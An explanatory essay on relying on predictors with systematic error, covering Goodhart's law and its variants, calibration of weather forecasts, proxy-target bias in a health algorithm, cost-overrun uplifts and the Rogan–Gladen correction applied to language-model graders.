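# How to rely on a predictor whose errors are systematic

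## Systematic error and Goodhart's law

A predictor is any person, formula or trained model whose output someone uses to make a decision. A doctor's prognosis, a bank's credit score and a weather service's rain forecast all come from predictors. All predictors make errors. Random errors fall on either side of the truth and tend to cancel over many predictions, but systematic errors lean one way and do not. How much harm systematic errors do depends heavily on how someone uses the prediction. A person who only wants to know what to expect can tolerate errors that would do serious harm to a person picking the most promising of a thousand options.

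V is the true value, which the decision-maker cares about, and M is the prediction of V. The error is e = M − V, which is positive when the prediction is too high.

### The parts of an error

Suppose a village cooperative wants to put up a wind turbine, and pays a survey firm to predict the yearly output of each candidate site in megawatt-hours. One can write the firm's error at any site as a sum:

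e = c + b(x) + ε

The first term, c, is an offset that is the same at every site. The second, b(x), is a bias that depends on the kind of site x, such as a hilltop or a valley, and is defined to average zero over the sites where the firm tested its method. The last, ε, is noise from causes such as a calm month during the survey or a misread dial. If the firm surveys one site n times independently and averages the results, the typical size of the noise falls in proportion to 1/√n, but c and b(x) do not change. Those two terms make up the systematic error, which recurs in the same direction under the same conditions.

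The table shows two survey firms' predictions for four sites, with noise left out. The first firm's predictions are 50 too high everywhere. The second firm's are right in valleys and 100 too high on hilltops, so its average error over these four sites is also 50. The cooperative needs 600 a year to repay its loan.

| Site | True output V | M, first firm (always 50 too high) | M, second firm (hilltops 100 too high) | Second firm, less its average error of 50 |
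|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley A | 630 | 680 | 630 | 580 |
| Hilltop B | 570 | 620 | 670 | 620 |
| Valley C | 520 | 570 | 520 | 470 |
| Hilltop D | 480 | 530 | 580 | 530 |

For the first firm, M = V + c, so the difference between any two predictions equals the difference between the true values, and the predictions rank the sites correctly. The offset therefore does no harm if a cooperative has already decided to build one turbine and only wants the best site. But if the cooperative wants to know which sites exceed 600, it will accept hilltop B, which is predicted at 620 but produces only 570, too little to repay the loan. The same problem arises whenever someone compares M with something the predictor did not score, such as another firm's estimate or the option of not building.

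The second firm's predictions wrongly rank B above A and D above C. A varying bias reverses the order of two options when their biases differ by more than their true values do, and in the opposite direction. Here the biases of A and B differ by 100, while their true outputs differ by only 60. Subtracting the average error does not help, because it removes c and leaves b(x) unchanged. In the last column, the cooperative now rejects the one site that would have paid for itself and builds on one that will not.

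Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the point about constant offsets for programs that grade the output of language models (systems trained to produce text). If the grade is always the true quality plus a constant, the grades are numerically wrong but rank every answer correctly, so keeping the top-graded answer cannot systematically lower quality, however many answers are graded. The safety of choosing by M therefore depends on whether the error differs between the options, and the size of the average error is a poor guide to it.

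### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about choosing a measure and steering by it comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the British monetary authorities changed how they managed money and credit. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described the experience that followed as troublesome in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984, a reprint of a 1975 paper). *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account in his voice that a central-banking blog posted without a byline, explains that central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they set targets for the money supply. According to this account, each country tended to pick the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down. The oil shock and a property crash might explain some of that, but the breakdowns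 looked worst for the measures that the banks had picked as targets.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when the authorities use it for control. By this account, he meant the remark as a humorous throwaway line, based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis. The account contrasts it with the Lucas critique, economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relations estimated under the old policy stop holding.

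The wording that most people know came two decades later, from other fields. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the auditing of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), produced the now familiar version, which FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* quotes as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her wording is catchier than Goodhart's and makes a stronger claim, since he described a tendency in the relation between two quantities and she left out the qualification. Neither version gives the mechanism.

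*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relation between a goal (V here) and its proxy (M). Building on an earlier classification by Garrabrant, the paper distinguishes four mechanisms for this collapse, and the cooperative can encounter all four.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the simplest form. Because M is the sum of V and an error, selecting for a high M selects for both a high V and a high error. If the cooperative surveys forty sites and picks the one with the highest prediction, that site probably leads partly because its survey year was windy. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that only a measure with no error avoids this.

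*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relation between M and V no longer holds. This can happen because the predictor's simple rule was only a fair approximation in the middle of the range, or because a different process takes over at the edge. For example, windier sites produce more electricity in ordinary winds, but at the very windiest sites the turbine is shut down for part of the year to prevent damage. A firm that learned its rule from calmer sites will make its largest error on the site it ranks highest. Manheim and Garrabrant give a related case, a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for.

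In *causal* Goodhart, the decision-maker's own action breaks the relation. For example, if a developer builds enough turbines on the best ridge, they slow the wind for one another, even though the survey was accurate for the ridge before construction.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a landowner who wants the rent cuts back the trees around the gauge the week before the survey, then lets them regrow. This is gaming, a change in what the predictor observes without a matching change in V.

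Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. His case involved governments, banks and borrowers responding to policy, so it is mostly causal and adversarial. But regressional Goodhart may also have contributed. Central banks chose the measure of money with the steadiest record, and the steadiest record among several is likely to be partly luck. The chosen measure would therefore have become somewhat less steady even if nobody had put any pressure on it, though luck alone seems a poor explanation for breakdowns as large as those the 2018 account describes.

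Some Goodhart effects leave a ranking intact. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model people who alter their own data, at a cost, to raise a formula's prediction for them. When the cost depends on the absolute size of the alteration, everyone shifts the data by the same amount. Every prediction then rises by the same constant, which preserves the ranking, and the statistician can repair the formula by lowering its intercept. When the cost depends on the alteration as a percentage of the true figure, people with larger true figures alter them by more. The bias then differs from person to person, and the statistician has to change the formula's slopes. These two cases correspond to the two firms in the table, but here the error comes from people altering their data.

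### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, gave the name "Goodhart's curse" to the sharper claim that anyone who optimizes a proxy M hard enough, in the hope of getting V, will in effect be searching for places where M is too high. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want), presents it as a combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest-rated option to be worth less than its rating even if each rating is unbiased. Because M = V + e, a very high M can come from a very high V or from a large upward error, and a search based only on M does not distinguish between them. This can happen without bad intentions, and searching more options gives more errors to find.

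In a worked example from Wahi, a language model can produce five different answers. The most common appears half the time and is worthless. The rarest appears once in two hundred tries and is nearly as bad, with a true quality of 0.1 on a scale from zero to one, but the automatic grader gives it a perfect 1.0. Across answers in their ordinary proportions, the grader's average error is about −0.008, so an auditor who sampled ordinary output would find the grader very slightly strict. But if the model produces a thousand answers and we keep the one with the highest grade, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that we pick the rare bad answer. Wahi invented the figures, so they show that an error too rare to register in a test of average accuracy can decide nearly every choice, but not how often this happens.

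Correcting M first and then optimizing the corrected figure often works, but the correction is also an estimate. The standard remedy for the optimizer's curse needs a prior (an opinion, held before seeing M, about how good options generally are) and an estimate of how noisy each prediction is. If either contains a large mistake somewhere, according to Arbital, a wide enough search will tend to pick options that the mistake makes look better than they are.

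According to the Arbital entry, nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions under which the curse holds. The entry also gives a counterexample, which it credits to Garrabrant, in which V and M follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions) with a positive correlation. The option with the highest M will then have a lower V than predicted, but choosing it is still the best available policy and will probably yield a very high V.

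Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, have since filled in part of the answer. They ask what happens to the expected V among cases where M exceeds a threshold m, as m rises. In the normal case, with V varying more than e and the two independent, expected V grows roughly as

m × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e))

so that if the variance of V is four times that of e, cases selected at a very high threshold deliver about 80 per cent of that threshold. The correlation between M and V among the selected cases does fall towards zero, which means that M becomes useless for telling the finalists apart. The finalists are good all the same, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form.

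Errors have a heavy tail when extreme errors are far more common than a bell curve would allow. If the errors instead have a heavy tail and V does not, a huge M almost always comes from a huge error. Earlier work summarized in the paper found that if the error is independent of V, expected V stays below some ceiling however high the threshold goes. The paper adds a case in which the largest errors also tend to accompany the lowest true values. Expected V then falls to its minimum as the threshold rises, which the paper calls the strong form.

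Goodhart's curse therefore occurs only when large upward errors are more common than large true values and the search is wide enough to reach them. Unfortunately, ordinary test data provide the least information about the tail of the error distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi list the study of such tails in real applications as future work.

### Reading a forecast and selecting by it

A predictor's advertised accuracy is an average over the cases it was tested on. The decision-maker instead needs the expected V given the prediction, the fact that this option was chosen because of the prediction, and whatever changes once people act on it.

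Each of those conditions can change the answer. Suppose the survey firm's errors average zero over its two hundred test sites. The cooperative has a prediction of 700, so it should first ask what sites predicted at 700 went on to produce, which may well be less than 700 even though the overall average error is zero. Then it should take into account that it picked this site because 700 was the highest of forty predictions. If the firm knew exactly what sites predicted at 700 produce on average, for each kind of site, and the sites' outputs and errors were independent of one another, this second condition would add nothing, because the cooperative chose on M alone. In practice it matters, because few test sites had predictions near 700 and the firm's figure for such sites is a guess extrapolated from lower predictions. Finally, the cooperative should consider the reactions of the neighbours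 who build on the same ridge and the landowner with the saw.

These problems need not affect someone who only reads the forecast. Suppose the turbine already stands on a hilltop that the cooperative chose years ago for its road access, and the treasurer wants a figure for next year's budget. The firm's predictions for hilltops are 100 too high, so the treasurer subtracts 100. This ordinary bias correction may be enough, provided that the site resembles the hilltops where the firm measured its error and that nobody will behave differently because of the forecast. The prediction played no part in the choice of site, so there is no reason to suspect that its error is unusually large.

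The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986), a short item on Goodhart's move to a City money-market firm, put his law in these terms: a statistic that gives true readings when people use it for observation gives false ones when they use it for control. The writer thought the Chancellor's new target for sterling M3, then the preferred measure of the money supply, was so ludicrous that everyone would ignore it, and that sterling M3 would therefore become reliable again.

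The Goodhart caution applies once a predictor is used to select cases, and selection can be weak or strong. Manheim and Garrabrant model selection as keeping every case with M above some level, so even a pass mark counts. A cooperative that uses the survey to rule out the four lowest-scoring of its forty sites has selected weakly, and the errors at the remaining thirty-six will be much like those in the firm's tests. If it has the firm score every field in the county and builds on the highest-scoring one, the average error in the tests is a very poor guide to the error at that field.

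## Measuring an error of known direction and correcting for it

The treasurer could subtract 100 from a hilltop prediction because somebody had compared the firm's earlier predictions with the electricity that turbines later produced. Without that comparison, the treasurer would sense vaguely that the firm predicted too much electricity but wouldn't know how much to subtract.

To measure the error, one compares past predictions with their outcomes, first overall, then for each kind of case, and then for the cases the decision rule would select. The last step, which is easy to forget, is to check that the predicted quantity is the one that matters.

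### A record of rain forecasts

Rain forecasts suit this procedure because each one gives a probability and can be checked against the weather within days. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, studied the chance of rain or snow that The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, published on its website for the same day and each of the next nine days. The website had no archive of its forecasts, so Bickel and Kim saved them daily from November 2004 to January 2006. They started with one city in each state and dropped eight whose nearest weather station was too far away or at too different an elevation.

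They also had to match the outcomes to the forecasts. The forecasts covered 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., so they counted only rain in those hours, and for same-day forecasts they left out rain that fell before the forecast appeared. Counting the night as well would have added more rain and made the forecasts look less excessive than they were.

To test a 20 per cent forecast of rain, we have to count how many of the days with that forecast were wet, because one dry day cannot show that the forecast was wrong. A calibration table compares each stated probability with how often the event happened, and a predictor is well calibrated when the two figures agree. The Weather Channel gave a same-day forecast of 20 per cent 4,930 times, and rain followed only 5.5 per cent of the time.

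Could that gap be chance? If rain really follows a fraction f of such forecasts, then in 99 per cent of samples of N forecasts the observed fraction should lie within

f ± 2.576 × √(f(1 − f)/N)

For f = 0.20 and N = 4,930, the range is 18.5 to 21.5 per cent. The formula treats the forecasts as independent, but the weather in neighbouring cities is correlated, so the real range is somewhat wider, though it is unlikely to extend to 5.5 per cent.

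Over all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance of rain was 23.2 per cent and rain followed 18.0 per cent of the time, so the forecasts were too high by an average of 5.2 percentage points. Few of the forecasts fit that average. The average error was 8.6 points from April to September and 2.9 from October to March. Same-day forecasts between 40 and 90 per cent were about right, while those of 20 per cent were far too high. Forecasts for seven days ahead were slightly too low on average. Subtracting 5.2 points from every forecast would therefore leave the same-day forecasts of 20 per cent too high and make those of 60 per cent too low.

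Which of these errors matters depends on the forecast probability at which someone acts. A stallholder who stays at home when the same-day forecast reaches 60 per cent can use the forecast without correcting it. A walker who packs a raincoat at 20 per cent will need it on only about one in eighteen such days.

For a follow-up paper, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) gathered almost 13 million forecasts from three providers between November 2008 and October 2010. The figures in the calibration table below come from their *TWC West*, which covers The Weather Channel's forecasts for California and Nevada. A dash marks a cell with fewer than 30 forecasts.

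| Stated chance of rain (%) | Observed, all lead times (%) | Observed, six days ahead (%) | Observed, nine days ahead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 13 | 16 |
| 20 | 16 | 15 | 19 |
| 30 | 34 | 35 | 24 |
| 40 | 48 | 50 | 24 |
| 50 | 50 | 48 | 17 |
| 60 | 46 | 55 | 37 |
| 70 | 79 | 94 | – |
| 80 | 86 | – | – |
| 90 | 90 | – | – |
| 100 | 97 | – | – |

When forecasts made nine days ahead gave a 50 per cent chance of rain, it rained about one time in six. This error is not visible in the column for all lead times. In that column, rain followed forecasts of 60 per cent slightly less often than forecasts of 40 per cent, probably because the two groups have different mixes of lead times. In the earlier data, more than half of the 60 per cent forecasts were for eight or nine days ahead, when the forecasts were at their worst, compared with about a fifth of the 40 per cent forecasts.

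Bickel and Kim traced the excess at the low end to an editing tool. The channel's forecasters adjusted probabilities indirectly, by changing a verbal description, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". An algorithm then made the smallest change to the probabilities that would fit the new words. Any chance up to 29 per cent counted as a dry forecast, so the tool seems to have treated all the dry probabilities as nearly equivalent. Knowing the cause helps in judging how long a bias will last, and this one would probably last as long as the tool did.

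### When the predictor forecasts the wrong quantity

A calibration table compares M with the recorded outcome, which may not be V. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found a case where this difference affected millions of patients. American health systems used a commercial program to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk qualified automatically, and doctors were prompted to consider those above the 55th.

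The program did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5 per cent of predicted risk, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have passed the program.

But the hospital wanted to find patients with complex health needs. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases reduce the care Black patients receive. As a result, an accurate forecast of cost understated Black patients' need relative to White patients'.

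To estimate the effect on enrolment, the study simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The study also trained new predictors on the hospital's own data, each with a different target. The highest-risk group was 14.1 per cent Black when the target was total cost and 26.7 per cent Black when it was active chronic conditions. The second predictor was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, against 16.5 per cent for the cost predictor. The change in enrolment was smaller than in the simulation, probably because the simulation compared patients by the illnesses they turned out to have, which are not known when a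 prediction is made.

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. The scheme should go to the patients it would help most, and health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. That may be roughly right, but a very ill patient may gain little from extra appointments. Still, the choice of what to predict affected who got help more than any adjustment to the cost forecasts could have, because those forecasts were already accurate about cost.

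### Recalibration and uplifts

If the target is right, the simplest correction is recalibration, which means replacing each prediction with the average outcome of past cases of the same kind that received the same prediction. For example, a same-day forecast of 20 per cent from the 2004–2006 record becomes 5.5 per cent. When the prediction is an amount, one can subtract the average error for that kind of case, as the treasurer did. If the error is a constant offset, one can subtract the same figure in every case.

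Recalibration adds no information. In the 2004–2006 data, it rained after 12 to 32 per cent of the nine-day forecasts, depending on the stated chance of rain. Recalibrated nine-day forecasts therefore all lie within that range, near the overall frequency of 21 per cent, which is an instance of shrinkage. Recalibration removes the forecasts of 0 and 60 per cent that the channel had no basis for giving.

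Cost estimates for large projects tend to err in the opposite direction, with M below V. The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on optimism bias notes that project appraisers tend to be too optimistic and tells them to adjust their estimates of cost, benefit and duration explicitly, using data from past or similar projects.

Reference-class forecasting is a systematic way to measure an error of known direction and correct for it. The forecaster sets aside the project's details, finds a class of comparable finished projects, and looks at how far their costs exceeded the estimates. Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large projects, brought the approach into British transport planning. His *Procedures for dealing with optimism bias in transport planning*, written with the consultancy COWI, discusses the causes of the bias and the institutions that sustain it, and suggests ways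 to reduce it.

Suppose the cooperative's engineer estimates that a turbine will cost £1 million. Ten comparable village projects finished at −5, 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90 per cent above their estimates. The average overrun is 26.5 per cent, so the cooperative should expect to pay £1.265 million. If it wants a budget that would have been enough for eight of the ten projects, it has to add 40 per cent and set aside £1.4 million. The uplift depends on both the bias and how much risk of overspending the cooperative will accept. The Department for Transport's *TAG* workbook on optimism bias provides curves, produced by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, that relate the uplift to this risk for transport projects.

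An appraiser with no such record has to use generic figures. NHS Wales' *Optimism bias* reproduces Treasury guidance that gives an uplift of between 6 and 66 per cent on the capital cost of non-standard civil engineering, based on a 2002 study by the engineering firm Mott MacDonald. The range is so wide that choosing a figure within it matters more than deciding to apply an uplift. The adjustment remains part of official practice. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* provides worked examples for *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending. One chapter covers the original adjustment for optimism bias, and another covers optimism bias, risk and contingency.

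In 2016 the Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reported that rail estimates including the uplifts and contingencies then in use rose by an average of only 7 per cent between project stages. The department considered this reasonably accurate but still planned to update its uplifts. It also warned that an optimism-bias level of 20 per cent does not mean the original forecasts were 20 per cent too low, because the comparison behind that figure left out the contingency allowance. An appraiser who overlooked this could correct for the same overrun twice.

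### Correcting a count of yes-or-no verdicts

Many predictors give only a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether a test is positive or an answer is correct. Suppose a company photographs its 1,000 turbine blades with a drone, and a program flags the blades that look cracked. Engineers have measured that the program flags 90% of cracked blades (a sensitivity of 0.9) and leaves 80% of sound blades unflagged (a specificity of 0.8). It flags 340 blades, an observed rate of 0.34, and the company wants to know how many blades are actually cracked.

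The flagged blades are a mixture of cracked blades and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of a screening test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

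For the blades, this is (0.34 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.7 = 0.20. As a check, if 200 of 1,000 blades are cracked, the program flags 180 of them and 160 of the 800 sound ones, which makes 340, or 0.34 of the total.

The direction of the bias depends on how common cracks are. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity) and too low when it is above. For the drone program, this threshold is 0.2 / 0.3, or two-thirds. In a neglected wind farm with 90 per cent of its blades cracked, the program would flag only 83 per cent. So someone who has learned from well-kept farms that the program overcounts, and who always adjusts its count downwards, will increase the error at the neglected one.

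The formula corrects the count of cracked blades but doesn't identify which blades are cracked. Of the 340 flagged blades, 180 are cracked, so a flagged blade has a 53 per cent chance of being cracked.

### A predictor that is reliably wrong

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a verdict is as evidence. It is the probability of the verdict if the blade is cracked divided by its probability if the blade is sound. Multiplying the odds before the verdict by this ratio gives the odds after it. A flag from the drone program has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. Before the flight, the odds of a crack were 200 to 800, or 0.25. After a flag, they are 0.25 × 4.5 = 1.125, which is again a 53 per cent chance.

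Of two other programs, the first gives the right verdict on 90 per cent of cracked blades and 90 per cent of sound ones. A flag from it has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the absence of a flag has a ratio of 1/9. The second gives the wrong verdict on 90 per cent of both kinds, perhaps because someone swapped two labels in the code, so its ratios are 1/9 for a flag and 9 for the absence of one. The two programs provide the same information, and an engineer who knows about the swap can reverse the second program's verdicts to make them as accurate as the first's.

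The Rogan–Gladen formula makes the reversal automatically. The second program flags 10 per cent of cracked blades and 90 per cent of sound ones, so if 20 per cent of blades are cracked, it flags 74 per cent of all blades (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74). From that figure the formula gives (0.74 + 0.1 − 1) / (0.1 + 0.1 − 1) = −0.16 / −0.8 = 0.20, which is the true share of cracked blades.

Correction can't help if a program's verdicts are unrelated to cracks. If the program flags the same fraction of cracked and sound blades, each verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that a blade is cracked. Sensitivity plus specificity then equals 1, so the formula would require dividing by zero.

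An overall figure such as "wrong 90 per cent of the time" is not enough to show whether reversing a predictor's answers would help. If a tenth of the blades are cracked, a program that flags every blade is wrong 90 per cent of the time and one that flags none is right 90 per cent of the time, but neither helps us find the cracked ones. Before reversing a program's answers, we need to know that it errs on both cracked and sound blades. Reversal also works only when there are two possible answers. If an adviser names the best of five sites and is wrong nine times in ten, we learn to avoid the site he names, but we still have four to choose from.

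### Correcting automated graders

Developers of language models often have another language model grade the answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. They report the share of answers that the grader marked correct. The grader can mark wrong answers correct and correct answers wrong, so this share is an observed rate that may differ from the true one. Work from 2025 and 2026 applies the blade arithmetic to it.

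Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They treated the human votes as the truth and had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, grade the same pairs. They used a tenth of the pairs to measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity, tested the correction on the rest, and repeated this over 100 random splits. The raw win rates were biased for all six models studied. The correction brought the average bias close to zero, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99 per cent of the splits. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

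Anyone with enough human labels to measure the grader's errors could instead use those labels to score the models directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected grader gives a less variable estimate than direct scoring with the same number of human labels. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven graders they examined was good enough, although the stronger ones came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

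Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the Rogan–Gladen formula with a simpler alternative, prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the grader's average error on the human-labelled answers from the grader's raw score on the rest. If the drone program flags 34 per cent of a random sample of blades and 20 per cent are cracked, the average error is 0.14, and the corrected estimate is 0.34 − 0.14 = 0.20, as before. They prove that in large samples this estimate varies less than the Rogan–Gladen estimate, provided that the answers given human labels are chosen purely at random.

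If that condition fails, the simpler method can be wrong when the formula is right. Suppose the engineers measured the drone program's error on a collection of blades, half of which were cracked. The program flags 55 per cent of the collection, so its average error is only 0.05. Subtracting that from the 0.34 flagged in the field gives 0.29, but the true rate is 0.20. The Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 0.20, because sensitivity and specificity are the same in the collection as in the field. This is Lee and colleagues' main argument for the older formula, since developers tend to label one set of answers in advance and reuse it on new batches with a different share of correct answers.

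However, sensitivity and specificity can also shift. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers than in Qwen's. Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula with the same sensitivity and specificity for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 19 to 49 points.

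The correction assumed that the grader had the same sensitivity and specificity for both models. Under that assumption, the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J, or −0.127 / 0.38 ≈ −0.33. The formula therefore treated the whole raw gap as real and magnified it.

Measuring the grader separately on each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then stretched from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A refined form of prediction-powered inference, again with separate labels for each model, put Gemma ahead by about 15 points instead of 5. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, and treating a low J or a large difference as a reason to claim less. Passing this check does not guarantee that the correction is right. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance,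 but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

### Where correction fails

All of these corrections need outcomes, and organizations often record outcomes only for the cases they accept. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have. If it lends only above a certain credit score, it has no repayment records for people below that score. If a loan officer also accepts a few low scorers after an interview, the records will make low scorers in general look safer than they are, because the officer presumably chose the most promising of them.

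Checking only the flagged cases can badly distort a correction. Suppose engineers inspect only the 340 flagged blades and find 180 cracked and 160 sound. Every blade in their records has a flag, so sensitivity appears to be 1 and specificity appears to be 0. The two sum to 1, which makes a useful program look worthless.

The remedy is to inspect a random sample of the unflagged blades. A tenth of the 660 unflagged blades is 66, of which about 2 will be cracked and 64 sound. Each of these represents ten blades, so the engineers should count them as 20 and 640, which gives the correct sensitivity of 180/200 and specificity of 640/800. If they forget to multiply by ten, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a true rate of about −1.4, which is obviously impossible, but milder mistakes of this kind give believable numbers. A bank can similarly lend to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally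 reject, though this costs money and may be unfair to people who cannot repay.

Two cracked blades are very few to base an estimate on. If the random tenth had included five, the estimated sensitivity would drop from 0.9 to 180/230, or 0.78. The same problem limits how finely one can divide a calibration table. Bickel and Kim had over 169,000 forecasts, but they divided them into 220 cells, by eleven stated probabilities, ten lead times and two seasons, and ignored any cell with fewer than 40. With exactly 40 forecasts of 20 per cent, their 99 per cent range would run from about 4 to 36 per cent, so even an observed frequency of 5.5 per cent would not count as evidence of a bias. For a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, Lee and colleagues calculate that getting an interval narrower than 10 percentage points can take about 200 human labels, however many answers the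 grader marks. A decision-maker with a small record therefore has to choose between a coarse correction that misses real differences and a fine one that is mostly noise.

The bias may also change after somebody measures it. If the provider fixes it, a listener who still reads The Weather Channel's 20 per cent as 5.5 per cent will be wrong in the other direction. The cases may change, as when a grader starts grading a new model's answers. People may also react to the correction, as a project's promoters might if they know that an uplift will be added.

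Such changes are more dangerous when the predictor is weak. If the drone program's specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.75 unnoticed, the corrected rate rises from 20 to about 26 per cent, which is tolerable. For a program with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.6, the same five-point fall raises the observed rate from 42 to 46 per cent and the corrected rate from 20 to 60 per cent, three times the true rate. A company that relies on such a program has to keep inspecting a random sample of blades for as long as it uses the correction. With a program that weak, it may do better to estimate the rate of cracks from the inspected sample alone.

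## Judging how far to believe a predictor of uncertain accuracy

The corrections so far relied on records of past predictions and outcomes. When the record is thin, how far a decision-maker should believe the next prediction depends on how widely true values vary compared with errors. If the prediction is surprisingly high, it also depends on whether extreme true values are more or less common than extreme errors.

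### Shrinking a single prediction

Suppose the possible turbine sites in the county would each produce 500 megawatt-hours a year on average, with a standard deviation of 60, and that their true outputs are normally distributed. The cooperative hires a firm whose predictions are unbiased but contain normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 80. The firm predicts 700 megawatt-hours a year for one site.

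To work out what to expect, measure V and M as differences from the county average, so that the prior mean is zero. Let s² be the variance of V and σ² the variance of the noise, which is independent of V. We want the fraction k that makes kM the best guess of V. The leftover error, V − kM, should then have no correlation with M, because any correlation would let us improve the guess. Since M is V plus noise, this condition is

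s² − k(s² + σ²) = 0

and solving for k gives

E[V | M] = M × s² / (s² + σ²)

With normal distributions, zero correlation here means independence, so the formula gives the exact expected value.

For the cooperative, k = 3,600 / (3,600 + 6,400) = 0.36. The prediction is 200 above average, so the expected output is 0.36 × 200 = 72 above average, or 572. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 48, so the site has a 28 per cent chance of producing the 600 that the cooperative needs.

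A prediction of 700 should be marked down even though the firm is unbiased, meaning that sites which really produce 700 get an average prediction of 700. The cooperative needs to know what sites predicted at 700 really produce, and most of those are more ordinary sites whose surveys came out high by chance. Recalibration from a long record makes this adjustment automatically. The formula lets us make it when we have only estimates of s and σ.

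Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives an everyday example in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by their reviews, scored each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the list's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scored 3.97, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scored 4.88. Karnofsky notes that the site gave no formal reason for choosing ten.

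The shrinkage formula suggests how to choose the number of extra reviews. Averaging n reviews divides the noise variance by n, so k becomes n / (n + σ²/s²), and the number should be σ²/s². Ten is right if the variance among reviews of one beer is ten times the variance in quality between beers, which the site could check.

### Why repeated readings reach a limit

If all the error is noise, enough readings make the prior irrelevant. The lecture notes *Large samples* give the standard result that the expected value approaches the average of the readings as their number grows. But suppose the predictor also has a bias of unknown size. Our uncertainty about it has variance τ², and the same bias enters every reading, so the average of n readings has an error variance of

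τ² + σ²/n

The table uses τ = 2 and σ = 4.

| Readings n | Variance from noise, σ²/n | Total error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 16 | 1 | 5 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4 |

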